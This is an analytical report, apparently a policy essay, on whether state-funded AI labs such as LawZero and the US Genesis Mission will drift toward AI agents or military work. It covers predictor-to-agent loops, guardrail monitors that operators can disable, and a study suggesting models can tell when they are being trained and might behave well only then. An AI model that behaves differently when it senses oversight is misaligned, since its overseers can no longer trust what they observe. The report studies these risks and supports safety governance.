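# Pressure on state-funded AI laboratories toward agents and military work

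## What a non-agentic mandate is and how it can be lost

Non-agentic AI answers questions, makes predictions or explains things, but has no goals of its own and no power to act. An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with little human direction. The leading AI companies now put much of their effort into agents. Some researchers, the best known being the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want policymakers to back non-agentic AI because they think a system that only explains the world is safer than one that acts in it.

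A laboratory's mandate is the set of purposes and limits that its founding documents or funders lay down. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit under Bengio's scientific direction that Canada and Germany now help to fund, has a non-agentic mandate. Its stated aim is to build non-agentic AI that could speed up scientific discovery, oversee AI agents and improve the understanding of AI risks (LawZero, 2025). Governments that pay for AI research also tend to want military strength, a lead over rival countries and, increasingly, agents. A laboratory that gives way to those wishes undergoes mission drift, the gradual or imposed replacement of its stated purpose with another. It can drift toward agents or toward military work, and a rule that prevents one will not necessarily prevent the other.

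### What makes a system an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the distinction between agentic and non-agentic AI. It defines an agent as a system that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Agency comes in degrees and depends on three properties: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness.

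Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and reasoning. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances because they cannot move. Goal-directedness is harder to define, and the paper's test is whether a system prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program meets this test because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that has learned only to assign accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its designers artificially doubled the weight on one class.

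Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from huge collections of text, are hard to classify as agentic or non-agentic. After only this training, a model reproduces the patterns of human writing, and Bengio and his co-authors do not count it as goal-directed. Developers then usually give it goals by training it to follow instructions and produce answers that human raters like. Even without this second stage, the model can behave like an agent if its software puts a goal in every prompt.

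Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the danger that worries them most, an irreversible loss of human control. Removing any one should therefore remove most of that danger. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but drops goal-directedness and limits the affordances to reporting a probability.

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories about causes and effects that could explain the data, and weights each one by its fit to the data and its length. The weight falls exponentially with length, so ten extra bits of description divide it by 1,024. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the weighted theories. The design treats "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as different statements, which is meant to let the system learn from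 human text without imitating its writers or their goals. The system keeps no memory between queries.

The paper foresees three main uses for Scientist AI. It could help human scientists, for instance by proposing the experiments that would best decide between competing theories. It could serve as a guardrail, estimating whether another AI's proposed action is harmful and blocking it if the risk is too high. It could also help researchers find out whether and how anyone can build a safe superintelligence. Only the first use does not involve agents. A guardrail is needed only when an agent is acting, and the research on superintelligence explicitly includes agentic superintelligence. A laboratory with this mandate will therefore deal with agents from the start, and it has to check and study them without supplying them.

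### From predictor to agent

Turning a predictor into an agent requires very little change. Suppose a chemistry laboratory has a model that estimates P(G | a, s), the probability of reaching goal G if someone takes action a in situation s. A chemist wants to make a sufficiently pure compound, and the model returns 0.2 for raising the temperature, 0.5 for changing the solvent and 0.8 for adding a catalyst. At this point the chemist has three forecasts and is free to ignore them.

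A programmer now writes some software around the model:

1. Ask the model for P(G | a, s) for each available action.
2. Pick the action with the highest value, here the catalyst at 0.8.
3. Send the choice to a robot, which carries it out.
4. Measure the result, enter it as the new situation s, and go back to step 1.

This is an agent loop. Nobody has retrained the model, and its numbers are as trustworthy as before, but the whole system now has every property on the list. The model provides the intelligence, the rule in step 2 a preference for one outcome, the robot the power to act, and the running record in step 4 the memory that the model lacks.

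A guardrail makes the system safer by changing which action the loop selects, but the system is still an agent. For example, the same model might also estimate the probability of a serious accident as 0.001 for the temperature, 0.01 for the solvent and 0.1 for the catalyst. If the laboratory sets its limit at 0.05, the software rejects the catalyst and selects the solvent instead.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion without equations. A user could, deliberately or by accident, build a system that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answers with outside software and feeds the new observations back in. They mention military and economic motives for doing this, and give a dangerous new weapon as an example of a goal. As a technical safeguard, they propose using another copy of Scientist AI to estimate the risk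 of each question or answer and withhold any answer whose risk exceeds a set threshold. The copy must be at least as capable as the system it guards. They stress that technical measures are not enough and also call for legislation and international treaties.

The remedy is weakest where the user is also the laboratory's funder. Whoever operates a guardrail sets its threshold and can switch it off, and a government that has paid for the model may well be the operator. The paper also suggests that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails in place, would be a good starting point for safer agents in general. It adds that humanity may need a safe agentic superintelligence to defend itself against a rogue one, an argument that a defence ministry could use almost unchanged to justify building agents.

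Later work has moved the boundary of what is called non-agentic. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to one component, the Predictor, and puts any agency the system needs in explicit, audited software around it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same division. The surrounding software, called a scaffold, receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as deploying a software patch. A further layer compares the Predictor's forecasts with safety thresholds before it permits the action.

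The mathematics in *Safety from Honesty* covers only the Predictor. Its main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set amount even with a guardrail in place. The limit is the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with a similar error score. The second is the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because dangerous Predictors would have to make many coordinated errors and because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects its answers have in the world. They concede that nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice.

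Even if the product were zero, the theorem would cover only goals that arise inside the Predictor. It does not cover human misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, the guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor in an agentic system. A laboratory could therefore meet every technical condition for a non-agentic model and still develop agents. A mandate to "build non-agentic AI" does not specify whether it applies to the model or the whole system, and a funder who wants agents has good reason to apply it only to the model. Contract terms prohibiting agent loops would close that gap.

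### Why tools tend to become agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the early 2010s that advanced AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps. Such a tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to a person, who can use or discard it. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Because programmers can separate calculation from execution, Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. This separation can be as worrying as it is reassuring, since a programmer who can leave out the execution step can also add it back.

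The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes Karnofsky at length and thinks he is wrong, for an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason is that people want results more than advice. They want directions only so that they can reach their destination. Keeping a person in the process also limits speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system needs for a decision, improving the algorithm can make the system at most twice as fast. The better the AI becomes, the more a competitor gains by removing the overseer. Gwern applies this to war as well, pointing to the US drone programme, where a shortage of pilots and the pressure of operations seemed to be reducing human control to a formality.

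The technical reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which data to collect, how long to compute and which experiment to run will get more out of the same resources than one that cannot. Adaptive trials in statistics show the same effect, since they can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a fixed design requires. Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent can never do worse than the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting and so behave as a tool. As Gwern says, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when action is unhelpful. It also compares only performance, and does not account for the possibility that an agent that outperforms every tool may also do more damage.

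Some versions of the argument are narrower. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool whose owner asks it for the best plan within the owner's means. Those means include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the commercial case more bluntly, saying that laboratories are building agents because their users want them and because it is good business.

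The main reply is that agents are useful, but the predictor does not have to become one. Bengio and colleagues argue that non-agentic systems need not lose to their competitors, because the surrounding software can search databases, run code and gather information while the Predictor inside it remains honest and without goals. Their argument is stronger because much of a language model's knowledge comes from predicting fixed collections of text, and an agent can use that knowledge without any change in how the predictor learned it. Choosing experiments may not require an agent either. In the 2025 design, a separate model proposes experiments based on how much each would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, and people carry them out.

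This answers part of the technical argument, but Bengio's group clearly states that the safety argument no longer applies once developers train the Predictor on the consequences of its own actions. Gwern expects this kind of training to win. The evidence so far cannot settle who is right, because the 2026 paper sets out requirements but no finished algorithm for important parts of Scientist AI, including the step that sorts facts from claims.

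The reply partly concedes the economic argument by keeping the Predictor non-agentic but letting the product become an agent. A public laboratory has no customers to lose, so it could in principle keep its product non-agentic too. Its funders are under more pressure, because a ministry that sees its rivals deploying agents will question why it funds a laboratory that does not build them. The 2025 paper lists national security alongside profit among the forces behind the development of agents, and it predicts that military competition between countries will favor more autonomous systems.

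### Military work is a separate question

None of this depends on whether the work is civilian. The two distinctions cross, and each of the four combinations is easy to fill.

| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-agentic** | A model that predicts how a protein folds | A model that predicts how well an explosive design will work |
| **Agentic** | An AI system that runs a drug-discovery robot | A drone that selects and attacks targets without a human decision |

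Bengio and colleagues cite protein folding, the standard example of a scientific advance that needed no agent. They also discuss a drug-discovery robot as a narrow agent that people might operate safely if it acts only within its special field. Their list of ways a user could misuse Scientist AI includes explosives, bioweapons and election propaganda. A weapons programme would ask the model similar questions and would not regard them as misuse. Non-agentic AI can serve such a programme very well, because design work consists largely of predicting what a design would do if built.

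A ban on agents, then, does not keep a laboratory out of weapons research, and a civil clause, a research body's commitment to work only for civilian purposes, does not stop it from building agents for chemistry. Some work also does not fit neatly into the table. If a non-agentic guardrail approves or blocks each shot that an autonomous drone proposes, the laboratory that made it has kept to a non-agentic mandate in the narrow sense while supplying part of a weapon. Dual use, the usefulness of one technology for both civilian and military purposes, makes classification harder still, since the same model may change columns when a new customer starts asking it questions.

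### Money, appointments and legal direction

A state has three levers with which to move a laboratory from one cell of that table to another: money, appointments and legal direction.

A government can use funding to redirect a laboratory without giving an order. It announces a large programme for agents or defence, lets the older budget stagnate, and waits for researchers to apply for the new money. How long the funding lasts matters as well as the amount. A laboratory with a ten-year endowment can turn down an unwelcome project much more easily than one that must renew its grant every year, especially if the latter also depends on the state for computing power.

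A minister who appoints a laboratory's chair or director can change its policy without amending its founding documents, because the appointee interprets the mandate. A new director may decide that "non-agentic" applies only to the model, and not to systems built on it. A phrase like "public benefit" can easily be read to include national defence.

Legal direction means a statute, an executive order or a formal instruction that tells the laboratory what to do. It is the most direct form of pressure and usually the easiest for outsiders to see, since legislators and journalists can read the text and courts can sometimes review it. A grant condition combines legal direction with money, because the laboratory can refuse the condition only by refusing the grant. Many governments place research in an arm's-length body, a publicly funded organisation that ministers do not run day to day. This gives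 some protection against direct instructions, but much less if ministers still set the budget and choose the organisation's leaders.

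## LawZero, a non-agentic laboratory funded by Canada and Germany

LawZero fits this report's question most closely. Bengio founded it with donations to build non-agentic AI, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany offered it several times what its donors were known to have given.

### From donations to public money

Bengio began the work that became LawZero in the spring of 2024, according to Martin Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). The project developed inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded, and became a separate corporation in May 2025. He launched it publicly on 3 June with US$30 million in funding, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*. The money came from donors, but Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) describes a plan to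 start with open-source models and then scale up through partnerships with governments or other research institutions. By August, a grant from the Gates Foundation had brought the total to more than US$35 million, LawZero announced.

The two governments became involved with LawZero through industrial policy. On 8 December 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, agreed to launch a Canada–Germany Digital Alliance. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025) presents the alliance as a way to make both countries more productive. On 14 February 2026 the same ministers signed a joint declaration on AI. Most of it concerns secure computing infrastructure, commercialisation and skills training, but it also identifies LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation, according to the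 Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

Five days later, Solomon told an audience in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that the laboratory could not yet say how much money it wanted.

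A commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany was announced on 16 September 2026 at the ALL IN conference in Montréal. LawZero's announcement (2026) did not give each country's share. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, put Canada's contribution at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million, or a little over C$160 million. These add up to slightly more than C$300 million, perhaps because of rounding or the exchange rate, but either way each country is paying about half.

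LawZero had reported roughly C$50 million in donations by August 2025, so the public commitment is up to six times as large. If all of it arrives, the two governments will have supplied more than four-fifths of the known funding. Their true share would be somewhat lower because LawZero has since received other gifts, including computing resources that the chipmaker NVIDIA donated in July 2026. LawZero (2026) did not state their value.

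The new money will pay for researchers, computing power and an expansion into Europe, with an office in Berlin. LawZero will also set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, told Patriquin in July that he could see the staff growing from about 40 to 100 within a year and to well over 300 later.

Growth on that scale would soon leave LawZero needing more money from its funders. If each employee cost C$200,000 a year, a staff of 100 would cost C$20 million a year and a staff of 300 would cost C$60 million. C$300 million would cover five years of salaries for the larger staff and leave nothing for computing, which is one of the main reasons LawZero wanted the money. The same sum would last much longer at a smaller laboratory, which would then have less need to please funders.

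As of early October 2026, the commitment was three weeks old. The September announcement includes no payment schedule and no opening date for the Berlin office or the computing site, and news coverage since then has reported no progress on either.

### What binds the laboratory

LawZero is a nonprofit corporation, with no shareholders who can demand a return, and it does not belong to a ministry. In March 2026 it announced that Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, was joining its advisory council. The same announcement named the six members of its recently established board. Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. The other members are Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who leads the Carnegie Endowment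 for International Peace. LawZero does not list any board member as a serving minister or official of Canada or Germany.

Ardern and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, sit on the advisory council without pay. LawZero expects the board and the council to keep the laboratory to its mission and to its commitment to develop AI as a global public good. It also gave the same people priorities for the year that included raising funds and securing computing power.

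The laboratory's announcements and those of the Canadian government settle some questions of control and leave the most important ones open.

| Question | What the announcements of February to September 2026 contain |
|---|---|
| Legal form | A Canadian nonprofit corporation |
| Who sits on the board | Six named directors |
| Who appoints and removes directors | No rule |
| Who owns the models, and under what licence others may use them | No terms |
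| Whether LawZero must publish its results | No terms |
| Whether it may build or supply agents | A description of Scientist AI as free of goals of its own, but no prohibition |
| Whether it may work for armed forces | No clause either way |
| When a government may withhold money | No terms |

The by-laws or the funding agreements may contain answers to some of these questions. But until LawZero or the ministers point to a clause, an outsider can rely only on their descriptions of the project, which are much easier to change than a contract.

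In the long run, the rule on appointments matters most. If LawZero incorporated under Canada's federal statute for nonprofit corporations, its members elect the directors and can change its stated purpose with two-thirds of the votes cast at a members' meeting, so control of the laboratory depends on who the members are. If the directors were the only members, the board would largely choose its own successors. That would keep ministers out, but nobody could correct the board if it changed its mind about the laboratory's purpose. If the funding agreement gave each government a seat, ministers would gain a lawful way to seek changes to the mandate from inside the organization.

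The missing military clause should be read in a similar way. LawZero has announced no military project, and none of its stated uses for Scientist AI is explicitly military. However, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists cybersecurity, along with medicine and climate change, as a field where the system could speed up research. Cybersecurity is a typical dual-use field, since a model that predicts where software will fail can help people repair it or attack it. Some German universities commit themselves to civilian research, but the announcement does not extend such a rule to the Berlin office.

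### Insulation and the ministers' reasons for paying

LawZero has said that it chose the nonprofit form to be "insulated from market and government pressures, which risk compromising AI safety", as BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported on the day of the funding announcement. Because LawZero is a nonprofit, nobody can buy a controlling stake in it, and a minister cannot instruct its director as if it were a government department. Of the three means a state has of influencing a laboratory, the nonprofit form weakens legal direction and may weaken control over appointments, but it does not reduce the influence of money, because a funder can still decline to renew.

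The funders' aims therefore matter, and the ministers explained theirs in statements that LawZero published with the September announcement. Solomon spoke of "sovereign AI capacity" and of building the next generation of AI "on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister, stressed domestic capacity, good jobs and helping Canadian industries compete. Both also mentioned responsible development. Wildberger wanted technological sovereignty too, but he also cited the system's design, saying that Scientist AI pursues no goals of its own and offers an alternative to autonomous agents that people might be unable to control.

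Some of these reasons would still apply if LawZero began to build agents. Wildberger's objection to uncontrollable agents would count against the change, at least if the new agents were hard to control. The Canadian ministers' economic reasons would still hold, because a Montréal company selling agents would also create jobs and add to the country's AI capacity. According to Patriquin, Solomon has mentioned LawZero together with Cohere, a commercial AI developer in Toronto. Military work would be even easier to reconcile with the three statements, because none of them limits the project to civilian purposes and a government can reasonably count a defence application as sovereign capacity.

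The governments' wish to depend less on American AI is better evidence of what they will demand than a few sentences in a press release, where ministers are speaking to voters and routinely mention jobs. Global News' *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S* describes the February declaration as part of Ottawa's effort to build ties outside the United States. The American companies on which Canada and Germany depend increasingly sell agents. A guardrail made in Montréal does not replace those products and may make them more attractive. If the ministers judge LawZero by how much it reduces their dependence on American AI, they will eventually want something that can do the same work as the agents.

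The ministers signed the declaration on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference, and Solomon called AI foundational to "economic strength and national security" in the Government of Canada's announcement. The two countries are also negotiating a wider partnership agreement, and the German Federal Government's *Canada-Germany Joint Statement* lists both AI and security and defence among the areas it will cover. These facts show that the officials who pay for the laboratory already think about AI partly as a matter of security. They are not evidence that anyone has asked LawZero for military work, since the partnership agreement puts defence and AI under separate headings and ministers meet at security conferences for many reasons.

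Sovereignty and insulation can be compatible, because a state that wants to depend less on foreign companies has a good reason to shield its laboratory from them. LawZero also gains a great deal from computing power that no competitor can switch off. In the September announcement, Bengio said the backing would improve both nations' technological sovereignty. But in *Introducing LawZero*, his launch post from the previous year, he blamed competition between companies and between countries for pushing both to speed up AI development without enough caution. Canada and Germany are now funding LawZero partly to keep up in that competition.

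LawZero wants advanced AI to be developed and deployed as a global public good. If it trains a guardrail that detects dangerous actions better than any other, that goal implies letting American and Chinese developers use it, because an accident anywhere may harm everyone. But a minister who wants AI on Canadian terms might prefer to license it to Canadian companies first, or to keep it away from countries he distrusts. Both aims can be met if the staff and computers stay in Canada and the results go to everyone. Whether that happens depends on the licence, and the announcements don't give its terms.

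LawZero has some protection from government pressure because Canada and Germany each pay about half of its public funding, so it could refuse one of them without losing all of that income. This only helps when the two governments disagree, and both gave safety and sovereignty as their main reasons for funding it.

### A guardrail needs agents to guard

LawZero would face a pull toward agents even if its funders never mentioned them, because its most immediate product is a guardrail, which is needed by people who build and run agents. Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that the immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models. She imagined working with companies such as Cohere to integrate LawZero's method into their systems. She also said that LawZero might eventually produce a completely new model as an alternative to ChatGPT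 or Claude.

Solomon described the project similarly when he presented Canada's AI strategy in June 2026. He said LawZero was building AI to oversee the agentic systems that frontier laboratories were deploying around the world. That is a reason to fund non-agentic AI, but it assumes that agents will remain in use, and LawZero's product would have fewer customers if fewer companies used them.

Ramadori replies that the laboratory does not need the customers. He told Patriquin that if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, his staff would celebrate. A company with shareholders could hardly say that, and it is the best argument for the nonprofit form. But LawZero hopes to employ 300 people, and most of them would then lose their jobs. Patriquin also cites a forecast that sales of AI trust, risk and security products will reach US$21 billion a year by 2035.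 Such forecasts are often too high, but a funder looking for economic growth will notice the number.

Even a good guardrail might not make the world safer. Insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI, and many businesses hesitate to use systems whose behaviour they cannot explain. A guardrail that made agents insurable would remove one obstacle to their use. Suppose it prevents 80 per cent of the serious accidents that each agent would otherwise cause. If companies then run six times as many agents, total accidents rise by a fifth (0.2 × 6 = 1.2). If the number of agents only doubles, total accidents fall by 60 per cent. The case for guardrails is therefore strongest if companies would deploy agents at nearly the same speed without them, and LawZero's supporters can reasonably point out that companies are already doing so.

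Customers' requests could also change the product. When a guardrail blocks an agent's action, the task remains unfinished, so the agent's owner will want to know which action would have been allowed. Once the guardrail ranks the alternatives by risk, the owner will ask it to consider which of them would still complete the task. The guardrail would then be helping to choose the agent's actions, even though each request seemed routine and no customer had asked LawZero to build an agent.

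Published designs already move partway toward agents. *AI Safety* describes a system whose Predictor estimates an action's likely benefits as well as its likely harms. Estimating benefits helps in deciding whether a risk is worth taking, but a planner also needs such estimates to pick the most rewarding action.

Commercial dependence would create a different problem for the laboratory. A guardrail maker has to judge the products of the companies that pay it, a conflict of interest that has badly distorted credit ratings. Scientist AI's design partly addresses this by separating a company's claim that a product is safe from whether it is safe. This should keep the model from accepting customers' claims too readily, but managers could still choose a lenient threshold to keep a contract. Public funding helps here because a laboratory that does not depend on agent builders for its income can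 risk offending them.

### LawZero's own plans for agents

LawZero's plan included agents from the beginning. The launch post first describes the non-agentic system and its uses as a guardrail and a scientific tool, then lists a final aim of exploring how the same foundation could help design safe AI agents. Bengio hopes that agents built this way would have no bad intentions to guard against.

LawZero's later documents keep that order. The laboratory's *Research* page describes its work as a "multi-step pathway" to safe advanced AI. A non-technical overview listed there presents Scientist AI as a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them. The overview describes such systems as future "trustworthy anchors in a world of increasingly autonomous AI", which again presupposes that others will keep building agents.

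LawZero made its clearest statement about agents in July 2026, when it announced the safety theorem for its Predictor. Immediately after repeating the theorem's limits, it wrote that "agentic extensions are precisely the directions of current research at LawZero". The laboratory is therefore researching the kind of system that its main guarantee does not cover. This may be responsible, because somebody has to find out whether the guarantee can be extended, and the work could be entirely theoretical. But LawZero has also proposed experiments to test the theorem's assumptions, so it is studying agentic extensions while the evidence for those assumptions is still incomplete.

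Some of its other published work has little to do with building either kind of system. In one study, Fornasiere and colleagues masked part of the internal activity of existing language models, or added random noise to it, while the models processed a particular sentence. They then asked each model which sentence they had disturbed. The models, which had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use this kind of masking during training, so the result raises the possibility that a model could recognise when it is being trained and might behave well only then. Such research helps people oversee agents without building more of them, and it fits within a non-agentic mandate.

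The laboratory's description of itself has also changed. In August 2025 LawZero said that its research aimed to build "non-agentic AI". The September 2026 announcement does not use the term. It promises advanced, safe and capable AI whose answers are "unbiased by goals of its own", and contrasts this with systems designed to act autonomously. An undated LawZero jobs page still has the older wording, so the change may only be an attempt at plainer English. However, an agent that takes every goal from its user also has no goals of its own, so a laboratory could build one without contradicting the September announcement.

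These plans make mission drift at LawZero hard to recognise. If the laboratory announces an agent in 2029, critics will say that the funders got their way, Bengio will be able to point to the plan in his launch post, and both could be right. A government that wanted agents could press LawZero to reach the last step of its existing plan sooner, by offering money for a demonstration or asking why the agentic research was taking so long. The best protection would be a public rule on what LawZero must prove before it moves from the Predictor to agents, and who decides whether it has done so, but its announcements contain no such rule.

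Military pressure would be easier to see. The launch post and later announcements mention no military step in the pathway, so a weapons contract would be a new purpose. A guardrail for military agents would be harder to identify as a new purpose, because LawZero could present it as the oversight work it had always meant to do.

### Bengio's 2023 proposal for a network of laboratories

In "AI and Catastrophic Risk", a 2023 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio proposed a multilateral network of publicly funded laboratories. They would study how to make AI safe and how to defend people against a rogue AI, one that acts against human interests and nobody can control. He wanted several laboratories so that the failure or capture of one would not ruin the whole effort, and he wanted several countries to oversee them together.

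Bengio also proposed shared oversight as a safeguard against military use. He feared an arms race and a single government using powerful AI to dominate others. If several states oversee the work, each has a reason to stop the others from taking the results for themselves. This is a weaker safeguard than a civil clause. The network's purpose is defensive, but defence against a hostile AI is security work, and the methods may be useful to an army. Someone who learns how to disable a rogue system, for example, has probably learned something about disabling a rival's. The proposal therefore aims more to prevent national advantage than to keep the work civilian.

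LawZero resembles one laboratory from this network in that it is a nonprofit, works on safety and is funded by more than one country. But its two state funders are close allies, and the September announcement mentions no joint body through which they would oversee the work. The network was supposed to stop any country from treating the results as its own, whereas the ministers justified funding LawZero largely by the benefits to Canada and Germany.

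The original plan faces serious objections. States may refuse to share their best research with those they distrust, and are likely to form an exclusive group with those they trust. China might see a network of democracies as another competitor in the arms race the network was meant to prevent. Including China would address that worry but make Western governments much less willing to share sensitive results. Joint control is also slow, and a laboratory that needs several governments to approve each large purchase of computing power could fall far behind private companies.

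The laboratories would also have to keep some of their defensive research confidential, because it can reveal how to attack. The public could then no longer check whether the laboratories were keeping to their mandate, and would depend on overseers appointed by the governments that might want to change that mandate.

The hardest objection is that testing a defence against a dangerous AI may require a system nearly as capable as the one researchers fear, and possibly one that acts. A public network could therefore end up building powerful agents without any government giving up on safety. Bengio would presumably reply that a non-agentic system can do much of the defensive work by predicting and blocking an agent's actions, in which case the network could leave agents alone. If he is wrong, the network's defensive purpose would become a reason to build agents, and shared oversight would decide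 only which governments were in charge of them.

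## The Genesis Mission and its AI agents for science

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up scientific research with AI. President Donald Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and assigned it to the Department of Energy (DOE), which has 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs it. The official aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The programme has included AI agents from the start, whereas LawZero lists them as the last step of its plan.

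The Genesis Mission has no mandate to build only non-agentic AI, so it cannot drift from one. But DOE's scientists also build many models that only predict, and they now do this within a programme that promotes agents. What happens to their work gives some indication of how a funder that wants agents might treat a non-agentic laboratory.

### What Trump ordered

Section 1 of Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), places the United States in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the mission's urgency with that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The promised benefits include faster discovery and stronger national security. Defence work therefore fits the mission's founding purposes, and seven of the 26 research challenges DOE has since published concern national security.

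The order mentions agents in two places. Section 1 commits the mission to training scientific foundation models, which are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks, and to creating AI agents that "test new hypotheses, automate research workflows, and accelerate scientific breakthroughs". Section 3 sets up the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of supercomputers, data and AI software that must include agents to explore possible designs, evaluate experiments and automate workflows. Predictive models have a separate entry in the same list, beside simulations and design tools, and the order does not rank agents above predictive models or below them.

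Section 3 also gave the Secretary of Energy 240 days to review which federal laboratories have robots capable of "AI-directed experimentation and manufacturing". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a "closed-loop" platform that will power robotic laboratories. In this loop, an AI agent uses the result of each experiment to choose the next one, and the government owns the robots. The order calls for rules on who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments.

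The president controls the mission through his appointees. His science adviser leads it overall and issues guidance to keep the work in line with national objectives, and the Secretary of Energy may choose a senior political appointee to run it from day to day. Every year the secretary must update the list of research challenges to reflect progress, new national needs and the administration's research priorities. A president can therefore move the whole programme toward defence, or toward agents, without asking Congress to change its purpose. Researchers whose subject drops off the list would keep their jobs but find it harder to get money and computing time.

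The secretary must also report to the president each year on the platform's capabilities, its users, links between laboratories, research results, partnerships with companies and any further legal powers the mission needs. The report does not have to cover accidents, errors by agents or how much agents do without human approval, and the order does not require the secretary to publish it.

### What the order leaves out

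The order sets no limit on agents' autonomy. It does not identify any experiment that needs a person's approval or any equipment that an agent may not control. Its security rules cover classified information, cybersecurity, supply chains and the vetting of users, but they do not restrict what an authorised user's agent may do on the platform.

The order does not create an independent overseer either. Other laws still apply, and DOE's inspector general and Congress's auditors can investigate the mission as they can any federal programme. But they would have trouble judging whether an agent had too much freedom, because the order sets no standard for this.

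The gap matters most in biology. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out that a system combining biological data, large models and automated laboratories could speed up drug development but also make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens. Trump ordered new safeguards for such research in May 2025. When the Genesis Mission began six months later, his officials had not finished several of them, including a replacement for the policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens.

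Sokhansanj and Arnold also ask who will be able to use the platform. Federal rules clearly cover government-funded research, but it is less clear how they apply when a private scientist takes a federal model and does the laboratory work independently. They do not want to stop the mission, which they think gives the government a good reason to finish its biosafety rules and learn how to regulate AI-driven science.

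*The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research*, by the British think tank BISI, criticises the lack of public rules on data access, suppliers, intellectual property and the classification of models that researchers derive from government data. The criticism is only partly fair, because the order requires the secretary to write policies on several of these subjects. But it will still apply if he does not publish them.

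Gil has responded to worries about risk mostly by promising results. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), he acknowledged that many people in AI are concerned about expanding these systems so quickly. He expected progress in fusion and quantum computing, and a younger generation of scientists used to working with AI, to win them over. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about whether the systems work, but it does not address the fear that a capable agent will do something harmful, because a breakthrough in fusion would only show that the agent is capable.

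### How the laboratories use agents

DOE spent its first large sum on the mission in December 2025. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) lists 14 projects in robotics, automated laboratories and the autonomous control of large experiments. Another 37 awards went to preparing data and refining models. The money also supported the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, which is to build "self-improving" models for science and engineering. Congress had used that term before Trump's order, in a 2025 budget law that gave DOE US$150 million for such models, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold.

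In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects in its first open competition under the mission. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) promises the winners access to "AI agent frameworks", companies' AI models and the laboratories' supercomputers. An agent framework is software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in several steps. A team that applied to build a predictor therefore receives the means to turn it into an agent. No team has to use the software, but it greatly reduces the extra work that might otherwise have put a small team off building an agent.

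Companies supply many of the models. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that all 17 laboratories take part and that DOE has signed initial agreements with 24 companies. The partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, several of which are leading developers of commercial agents. These agreements need not tie the laboratories to any one company. Argonne National Laboratory's AI4HPC project, for example, treats the companies' models as interchangeable agents, so its researchers can switch suppliers.

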